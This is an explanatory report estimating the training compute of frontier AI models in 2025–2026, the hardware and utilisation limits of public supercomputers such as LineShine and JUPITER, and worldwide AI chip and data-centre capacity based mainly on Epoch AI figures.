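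Spending has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, more slowly than compute. The difference is consistent with the fact that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

### Estimates for the models of 2025 and 2026

| Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
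| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's inference |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26, some far less | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Opus 4 series | About 7 × 10^25 | Outsider's guess, revised after Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Mythos | About 10^27 | Outsider's guess, made before the statement |

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by then. It is unclear from public data whether nobody has trained a model that large or somebody has and kept the figure private.

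Anthropic has provided the best new evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's pre-training results, published in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan also disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic: Most Claude Models This Year Trained on Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site ITHome.

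The statement gives a ceiling for "most" models but no figure for any one of them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26. Nesov suggested assuming 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, based the higher guess for Mythos on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes him and notes that Epoch AI's long-run trend also predicted roughly 10^27.

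Nesov's own revision illustrates how much an outside estimate can move. He had inferred the size of the Opus 4 models from the economics of serving them, arriving at about 650 billion active parameters, and assumed 120 training tokens for each. The shortcut then gives:

**6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP**

After Anthropic's statement, Nesov lowered the size to 450 billion parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of his earlier estimate. The assumed number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, so the estimate depends on the square of the model's size. Overestimating the size by 40% therefore roughly doubles the result. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so the new estimate isn't independent evidence for it.

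The training compute of OpenAI's recent models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model released earlier in 2025, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected the next flagship, GPT-6, to exceed GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since published its pre-training loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Better data or algorithms can also lower the loss, so it can't be used alone to determine how many FLOP OpenAI used.

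Anthropic's statement makes the fivefold trend a worse way to guess a particular model's compute. Analysts had often assumed that a model at the frontier of capability must lie near the trend line, but several Claude models evidently lie well below it. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other developers' frontier models may not lie as far below the line. The statement doesn't refute the trend itself, which follows the models with the most compute from any developer.

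### Reinforcement learning

In 2020, pre-training used almost all of the compute needed to train a model. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a model's ability, and pre-training loss doesn't measure its effect. ITHome's *Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's "AI Speed Limit" Proposal* (2026) reports that Kaplan compared loss with an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 differed by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

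An estimate that covers only pre-training misses a significant part of the compute. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, but the company hasn't given separate figures for the two stages.

Outsiders find the reinforcement learning stage hard to estimate by either method. The operation count depends on how many attempts the model makes and how many of them the developer uses for updates, which are rarely public. Chip time is no easier to use because utilisation is lower than in pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, its main text gives 5% to 20% and its appendix 1% to 10%, which suggests how little outsiders know about utilisation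 at this stage.

If a developer divides its chip time equally between pre-training at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, reinforcement learning accounts for 29% of the FLOP. Applying 25% to all the hours would overestimate the total FLOP by 43%.

### Old bases and synthetic data

Developers often build a new model by training an old one further. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training existing base models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in the new model's total when the developer uses the base as a component, and records fine-tuning compute separately. Its growth analysis excludes fine-tuned models, and its counts of models above a given size include only new training runs. Adding up the totals of three models that include the same base would count that base three times.

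When a model trains on synthetic data written by another model, it is unclear whether its training compute should include the compute used to write that data. Suppose the teacher model has five times as many active parameters as the student. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP for each of the teacher's active parameters, or 10 for each of the student's, and training the student on that token takes 6. If a fifth of the training tokens are synthetic, writing them adds a third to the student's training compute. If the developer generates ten candidates for every one it keeps, writing them takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

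The European Commission counts the compute spent on private synthetic data, whereas Denain and Wu leave it out of the final run and treat it as research spending. These rules can put the same model on different sides of a legal threshold, as in this invented example:

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Further pre-training of an old base | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
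| Original pre-training of that base | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data from the developer's larger model | 1.5 × 10^25 | 10.5 × 10^25 |

The new work alone took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the base model brings the total to just under 10^26, the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and adding the synthetic data as well brings it over. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The new work alone would exceed that lower threshold, so the choice of counting rule wouldn't matter for this model.

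Data from a competitor's model adds little to a training run's FLOP count, even if the computation used to generate the data is included. Anthropic said that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long and Claude had 500 billion active parameters, generating them took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3% of a 10^25 FLOP training run. The data may have been worth far more to MiniMax than that share suggests, because it reflects training that Anthropic had already paid for.

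### Final runs, experiments and serving

Final training runs account for a small share of developers' research and development spending. Denain and Wu compared three companies, using press reports for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated the cost of each final run from its training compute, an assumed utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

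| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies didn't release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describing such experiments as essential before a long pre-training run, because the developer needs to know that its algorithm works before committing to it.

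MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% if Hailuo is excluded. The percentages are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP.

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

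Serving models takes a large but variable share of computing power. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute spending, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. In 2025 it split its computing capacity about evenly between serving and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Anthropic has moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, up to $640 million to serving free users, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use, which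 includes running Claude for its own staff. Anthropic said customers wanted more compute than it had, so serving them might have taken a larger share if it had had more chips.

Anthropic doesn't separate spending on final training runs from spending on experiments. If final runs took a tenth of the $5.93 billion, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, they would total about 3 × 10^26 FLOP over six months, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation. That is enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for a larger number of smaller runs, which Anthropic says it mostly does.

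## Could a national supercomputer train a frontier model?

No public supercomputer now running could repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4's, in a useful time. That run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. LineShine would need about four years to do that much computation at the utilisation Meta reached with Llama 3.1, and about ten years at the fastest training speed researchers have reported on LineShine. Smaller runs are closer to feasible. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. JUPITER could do 10^26 FLOP in four and a half months if one project had the whole machine, but in practice no project gets that.

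### Run times

The training-compute formula, rearranged, gives the length of a run. For 10^27 FLOP on LineShine, with its FP16 peak of 11 exaFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 35%, the result is:

**10^27 FLOP ÷ (11 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 0.35) ≈ 2.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years**

The table applies the same 35% to other machines. One of them, CNIS, is a Chinese exascale system that isn't among the five publicly verified ones. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having about 45,000 accelerators, each with an FP16 peak of 470 teraFLOP/s.

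| Machine | FP16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10 | 11 months | 9 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| LineShine | 11 | 10 months | 8 years | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| CNIS | 21 | 5 months | 4.3 years | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| JUPITER | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| FugakuNEXT (around 2030) | 150 | 22 days | 7 months | 4.1 × 10^26 |
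| Solstice (design of May 2026) | 400 | 8 days | 12 weeks | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,400 | 2.4 days | 24 days | 3.8 × 10^27 |

FugakuNEXT could match Grok 4's training compute in under four months, but it would do so about five years after xAI did. Solstice is the only public machine in the table that could do 10^27 FLOP within a few months, and it has no opening date.

These times cover only the final run. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 10% to 23% of the money spent on research computing. A public project that had to work out its own methods could therefore need four to ten times the computation. It could avoid some of that computation by copying published methods, but the companies that train most efficiently publish little about how they do it.

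### Measured training speeds

The assumed 35% is generous for LineShine. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes using the machine to train a 6.3-billion-parameter model that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed versions. The training sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s in BF16 on 20,480 nodes, 15.7% of those nodes' peak. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take two years and 10^27 FLOP would take twenty, while a 90-day run would yield only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

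Zhang and colleagues timed twenty training steps and averaged the last ten, so their figure doesn't account for the breakdowns that slow a run lasting months. But LineShine was new, and a team with more time might get better performance from it. The satellite model is a transformer, like language models, so its arithmetic is a fair guide to theirs.

AI companies report higher utilisation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40% to 70% for training frontier language models, though Llama 3.1's training fell below that. Utilisation varies more in the published runs that Zhang and colleagues collected. A 175-billion-parameter language model reached 55% on 12,288 Nvidia A100s, and a 60-billion-parameter one reached 23% on 6,144 of the newer H100s. On Frontier's AMD chips, a trillion-parameter language model reached 32% and a climate model about 16%.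 A protein-design model reached 45.5% on the Intel chips that Aurora uses, so low utilisation isn't inevitable on this kind of hardware.

### Memory and software

Zhang and colleagues also calculated LineShine's speed excluding time spent on communication and data loading. It rose to 2.16 exaFLOP/s, still only 22% of peak, so most of the shortfall occurs inside the nodes.

One cause is LineShine's shortage of HBM. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: four for the FP32 master copy, two for the BF16 working copy, two for the gradient, and eight for two running averages that the usual update rule keeps. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes for these alone, which would fill the HBM of about 56 Lux GPUs or 500 LineShine processors. Splitting the model over so many processors adds communication between them.

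Each LineShine processor also divides its HBM among eight groups of cores, giving each group 4 gigabytes. A group can read its own share at 450 gigabytes per second, but it can read HBM on the node's other processor at only 45, so programmers have to plan where each piece of data goes.

Zhang and colleagues spent most of their effort on this kind of work. On a single node, their first version of the six-billion-parameter model took 51.3 seconds per training step. Better use of HBM cut the time to 26.3 seconds, and rewritten matrix routines cut it to 7.7. After further work on communication and on PyTorch, the standard AI software, a step took 5.0 seconds. Launching operations and managing memory in PyTorch had taken about 24% of the running time, and the team reduced this to 1.9%. A model with eight billion parameters wouldn't run until they had reorganised the memory.

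Zhou and colleagues, who trained models of the forces between atoms, got a fivefold speedup on LineShine from similar changes. PyTorch on CPUs lacks a feature that lets Nvidia's chips compute and communicate at the same time, so the team wrote a substitute that reserves five of every 38 cores for communication. Developers who buy Nvidia chips get much of this software ready-made.

### Google's training machines

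Google designs its TPU pods mainly for training. A pod is a group of TPUs joined by Google's own links, without a separate network between nodes. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) traces five generations, from pods of 256 chips in 2017 to pods of 9,216 Ironwood chips in 2025. Peak speed in BF16 grew about 1,800-fold over that period. The paper's figure of 3,600-fold compares BF16 in 2017 with FP8 in 2025.

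| | One Ironwood pod | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 9,216 | 45,360 |
| BF16 or FP16 peak | 21.3 exaFLOP/s | 11 exaFLOP/s |
| HBM per processor | 192 GB | 32 GB |
| Total HBM | 1.77 PB | About 1.5 PB |
| Network bandwidth per processor | 600 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Bandwidth between halves of the machine | 77 TB/s | At least 440 TB/s |

The fastest machine in the TOP500 thus has about half the FP16 peak of a single pod. One pod would also be too slow for a frontier run, taking more than four years to perform 10^27 FLOP at 35% utilisation. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of the previous generation, spread across more than one data centre. Each pod processed different data, and the pods then combined their gradients.

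LineShine's network looks strong by comparison. Each Ironwood chip has more bandwidth than a LineShine processor but also does nearly ten times as much arithmetic, so LineShine has more bandwidth per FLOP/s. The two systems have similar total HBM, but the Ironwood pod has the advantage of concentrating its memory and arithmetic in a fifth as many processors.

Jouppi and colleagues list six features that they think define a good training chip, including large matrix units, short number formats, HBM, custom links between chips, and memory that software controls directly. LineShine has some form of nearly all of them, but it lacks Google's years of accumulated software. Google has kept the basic layout of its TPUs the same since 2017, even as transformers grew from nothing to 74% of the workload on its training chips, so its engineers can reuse programs from one generation to the next. Google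 also designs its chips and models together and can have tuned models ready when a new chip arrives.

### Keeping a long run going

An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, each controlling four TPUs, and a synchronised run across the pod needs every host to be working. If each host worked 99.9% of the time, all 2,304 would be working at once only about 10% of the time (0.999^2304 ≈ 0.10).

Google deals with this by connecting blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to redirect light from one cable to another. When a block fails, operators can swap in a spare from anywhere in the pod without moving cables. A pod has 144 blocks. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 of them, leaving 16 spare.

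Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers, which can damage a model without anyone noticing. Ironwood chips therefore repeat a random sample of their operations in idle moments and compare the results. These checks have found defective chips that passed every other test, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Google reported a "goodput" of 93% for Gemini 2.5, meaning that, after losses to failures, training progressed at 93% of its normal rate.

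Supercomputing centres have long experience with failures, but seldom in one job that lasts for months. LineShine's HPL run took four and a half hours. If each of its 22,680 nodes broke down once every five years, the machine would lose a node about every two hours. A training run protects itself by regularly saving checkpoints, which are complete copies of its state. The Young–Daly formula gives the best interval between them:

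**interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)**

If each save took two minutes and paused training, the best interval between saves for a run using all of LineShine would be about 21 minutes. The run would still lose nearly a fifth of its time, half to saving and half to repeating lost work. Saving in the background while training continues removes most of the time lost to saving.

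### Language models trained on public machines

The best-documented large run on a public machine produced Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main run took about three months and more than six million GPU-hours. The run used about 2,700 chips on average, a quarter of the machine's total.

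At its largest scale, 4,096 GPUs, each chip processed 723 tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 31% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The whole job ran at about 1.2 exaFLOP/s, not far below what Zhang and colleagues got from ten times as many LineShine processors. At the same rate, six million GPU-hours would give about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a sixth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta a year earlier, and just over 1% of Grok 4's.

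Reaching that efficiency took months of repairs. A fault in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had validated for Alps still contained it. Copies of recently read files filled up GPU memory, and other users' jobs slowed the shared storage so much that the team moved its training data to flash drives. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, the traffic from Alps looked like a cyberattack to internet providers, who might have blocked the whole centre.

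Problems that are rare on small systems became routine on larger ones. In the reinforcement learning software, two programs on the same node sometimes chose the same communication port. This happened about 0.6% of the time at small scale, but on 256 nodes the chance of at least one conflict was about 78%, which made long jobs impractical until the engineers fixed the problem.

Other public runs have been much smaller. Lucie, a French model with seven billion parameters, took 574,564 H100-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). It was trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 10^23 FLOP. If all the hours went into the final model, the chips averaged about 5% of their peak. Small models often run inefficiently on large machines, and the difference between Lucie and Apertus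 shows how much FLOP per chip-hour can vary.

In the United States, researchers have trained language models on Aurora's Intel chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports training runs over trillions of tokens. The largest model has 220 billion parameters, apparently with about 10 billion active at a time. Scaling efficiency stayed around 90% when the team went from 384 GPU tiles (each Aurora GPU has two) to 12,288, about a tenth of the machine. With so few active parameters, even training on ten trillion tokens would take only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

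The trillion-parameter run that Zhang and colleagues list for Frontier's chips was almost certainly a test of training speed that did not produce a finished model, although TechRadar says Frontier "has already trained trillion-parameter models". The run sustained 188 petaFLOP/s. A dense model of that size needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP for every trillion tokens, which would take about a year at that speed.

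LineShine's known training runs are for science. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) quotes an official of the Shenzhen Computer Federation listing work the machine has supported, which includes running large models but not training language models. An omission from a list in a news story is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Dividing a shared machine

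A company can devote most of its best cluster to one training run for three months. A public centre has hundreds of other users and usually limits how long a job can run. The Apertus team had to split its run into a chain of jobs, each of which saved a checkpoint shortly before reaching its time limit.

The Swiss centre was unusually flexible because its software can move nodes between groups of users without rewiring, so it could lend Apertus more chips near the release deadline. At other times higher-priority work took up most of the machine, and the centre guaranteed Apertus only a minimum. Coles and colleagues also mention competition from teams preparing Gordon Bell Prize entries, and a storm that interrupted the lake-water cooling.

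Researchers get limited time even on the largest machines. Zhou and colleagues had access to both LineShine and CNIS, and built models of atomic forces with 1.09, 2.47 and 11.5 billion parameters. They fully trained only the smallest, citing limits on time and computing power, and used the other two for speed tests.

Annual allocations of computing time also limit how large a training run can be. Lucie used roughly 5% of a year's hours on Jean Zay's H100 section. Training one model with all 12.75 million hours would have provided about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, if the chips had run as efficiently as they did for Apertus. The Genesis Mission's half of Lux provides about 14 million GPU-hours a year. A project that used all of them at 35% utilisation would get 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of 10^26.

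Paying customers can reserve larger blocks. TechRadar reports that they must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours on Lux every six months. That is 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough for about two-thirds of the computation used for Apertus.

### The argument for public AI computing

Coles and colleagues argue that public institutions need to be able to train large models themselves. Laid out in steps, their case runs roughly as follows:

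1. Science and public services will increasingly depend on general-purpose AI models.
2. Some of those models should be fully open, so that outsiders can reproduce them and check that their training data were lawful.
3. Companies rarely publish the data and code behind their models.
4. Public institutions therefore have to train open models themselves, which takes large machines.
5. Public supercomputers are large enough to do it.

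Few people would dispute the first step, and the third is largely true. The second is more open to challenge, because companies such as DeepSeek already publish the weights of strong models, and many researchers need only the weights to adapt a model to their own work. But researchers need the training data to check whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer, or to trace a harmful behaviour to its source. Apertus provides its data pipeline, training code and evaluations, which most commercial releases don't.

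The objection from scale concerns the last step. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that China's "intelligent computing" capacity reached 2,592 exaFLOP/s in September 2026, up 146% in a year. Official Chinese figures of this kind usually refer to FP16, and on that basis China's leading public supercomputer has about 0.4% of the country's AI capacity. If "large enough" means able to train models like Grok 4, the last step is false for every public machine now running.

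Defenders can reply that most public research doesn't need a model of that size. Training Apertus took a quarter of one national machine for three months. Zhou and colleagues' smallest model, with about a billion parameters, matched or came close to the best existing models on several tests of materials and molecules. Much safety research is also done at this scale, because an experiment on how training data shape behaviour may require training the same model many times with small changes. A hundred runs of 10^23 FLOP each total 10^25 FLOP, which LineShine could complete in about 75 days even at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured.

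This reply is convincing for open and scientific models, but making it means giving up the claim that public machines can keep pace with the frontier. The reply also covers only part of safety research. Some dangerous abilities may appear only in the most capable models, and a researcher studying those gains more from access to a company's model than from time on a public supercomputer. Public training runs also build expertise that governments would otherwise have to hire from companies. Coles and colleagues count their engineers' experience among the main results of the project.

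If Argonne builds Solstice and scientists get half of its hours, as they do on Lux, they could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in about five and a half months. Every other scientific project on the machine would have to stop for that long.

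## How much computing capacity AI developers have

AI data centres worldwide were running the equivalent of roughly 34 million H100 chips in late 2026, about 3,000 times LineShine's capacity. The companies that train frontier models can use only part of that, and the largest single site has about 3–4% of it. Press reports often confuse four quantities: all the AI chips sold so far, the chips sold in one quarter, the chips at the largest site, and the chips one developer can use. Companies rarely publish these figures, so most public ones are estimates by Epoch AI.

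| Quantity | Latest estimate, in H100-equivalents | Growth per year | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20.2 million by the end of 2025; about 40 million by September 2026 if the trend held | Tripled in 2025 | About 1.5 times either way |
| Chips sold in one quarter | About 4 million in late 2025; about 8 million in the third quarter of 2026 if the trend held | 2.5 times | About 1.5 times either way |
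| Largest site (Colossus 2) | 1.1 to 1.5 million | 3.3 times | About 1.3 times either way |
| One developer (OpenAI) | 1.7 million in December 2025 | 4 times | Range of 1.25 to 2.2 million |

### All the chips sold so far

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware but not how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how to estimate the number of chips from the revenue. For example, Nvidia earned $111 billion from this hardware between February and October 2025. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models based on Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each share by the chip's price. Prices are the main source of uncertainty, because large buyers get discounts and some of the revenue comes from other server parts. For H100 and H200 chips sold in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip.

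In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's, which is a good result for this kind of estimate.

The evidence for other manufacturers is thinner. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI works backwards from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it uses one disclosure from Amazon, a few analysts' estimates and the size of the data centres that house the chips. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

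The total of 20.2 million includes chips that had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to come online, and about 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later said that it took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale to a server manufacturer long before the chips reach a data centre.

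Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while sales are growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all chips sold, and chips from the latest twelve months make up 60%.

### Chips added each quarter

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

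Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined capacity was 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the second quarter's figure. That would be about a quarter of all the capacity sold worldwide if total sales stayed on trend.

Capacity grows because developers spend more money and get more performance for each dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so the 2.5-fold annual growth in capacity implies that spending grows by about 68% a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at a similar rate, roughly 70% a year.

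Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $28,000 in 2024 and that of a GB200 chip at about $37,000. The GB200 chip did 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so the price of an H100-equivalent fell to about $15,000. The newer GB300 costs perhaps 10% to 20% more than the GB200 for the same 8-bit speed, although it has more memory and is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

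### The largest sites

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The record that month was 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a Google site in Nebraska. It rose to 300,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana in June 2025 and about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in Ohio in May 2026. Colossus 2 then became the largest. Epoch AI estimated this growth rate, 3.3 times a year, from only ten records. When it repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the capacities and dates, 90% of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

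The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A ranking by power also has a different leader. The table's power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and its capacities are Epoch AI's June projections for November.

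| Site | Owner | Main users | Power for computing hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.0 million |

New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which need almost 50% more power than the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 for the same 8-bit speed. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites planned for around the start of 2028, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, would each have at least about 3.5 million H100-equivalents.

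### Measuring a site from outside

Epoch AI finds most sites in its data-centre database through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units with fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. When researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere around Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings identical to those Amazon has in Indiana.

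The cooling equipment shows how much power a site can use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The researchers count the units and the fans on them, measure the fans, and look up how much heat equipment of that size usually removes. They then calculate:

**power for computing hardware = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which led to an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the same building listed water flow equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

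Air-quality permits are a second source, because they usually list each diesel generator and its capacity, and the generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. For the Abilene site, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

If the company hasn't disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the kind the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip draws, including the chip's share of the server and network equipment. A wrong assumption about the chips would make the capacity estimate wrong even if the power figure were exact.

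About 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some initial estimates have been much further off. Researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no visible fans. Data centres below about 100 megawatts are hard to find.

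Epoch AI's dashboard put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, but its data on power use suggest about 1.1 million. A GB200 chip draws up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment, which gives 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the site's 946 megawatts can supply about 450,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The higher figure may include chips that SpaceXAI is still installing, since it was aiming for about 1.4 million in May. If 1.1 million is right, the site's peak FP16 performance is about 1.1 zettaFLOP/s rather than 1.4, and it would take about 30 days rather than 24 to perform 10^27 FLOP at 35% utilisation.

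### Do the 15.8 million include planned capacity?

In November 2026, ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reported that the 96 sites Epoch AI tracks use 15.8 million H100-equivalents. That total may include expansions that won't open until 2028, because Epoch AI's database also covers them.

ITPro's total of 15.8 million almost certainly excludes planned capacity. The June version of the database listed fewer than 60 sites and gave a date for each planned expansion. The capacity due to be running at those sites by mid-November adds up to about 12 million, and everything planned up to early 2028 adds up to about 30 million. The list now has some 40 more sites, so 15.8 million is a plausible total for running capacity but much too low for planned capacity. ITPro also gives 2.12 million for Colossus 2 and Abilene together, which matches the 1.1 million and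 1.0 million that Epoch AI projected for them.

Epoch AI estimated in December that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide. Dividing 15.8 million by 0.46 gives the 34 million at the start of this section. The 90% range for coverage is 30% to 79%, which would put the total between 20 million and 53 million.

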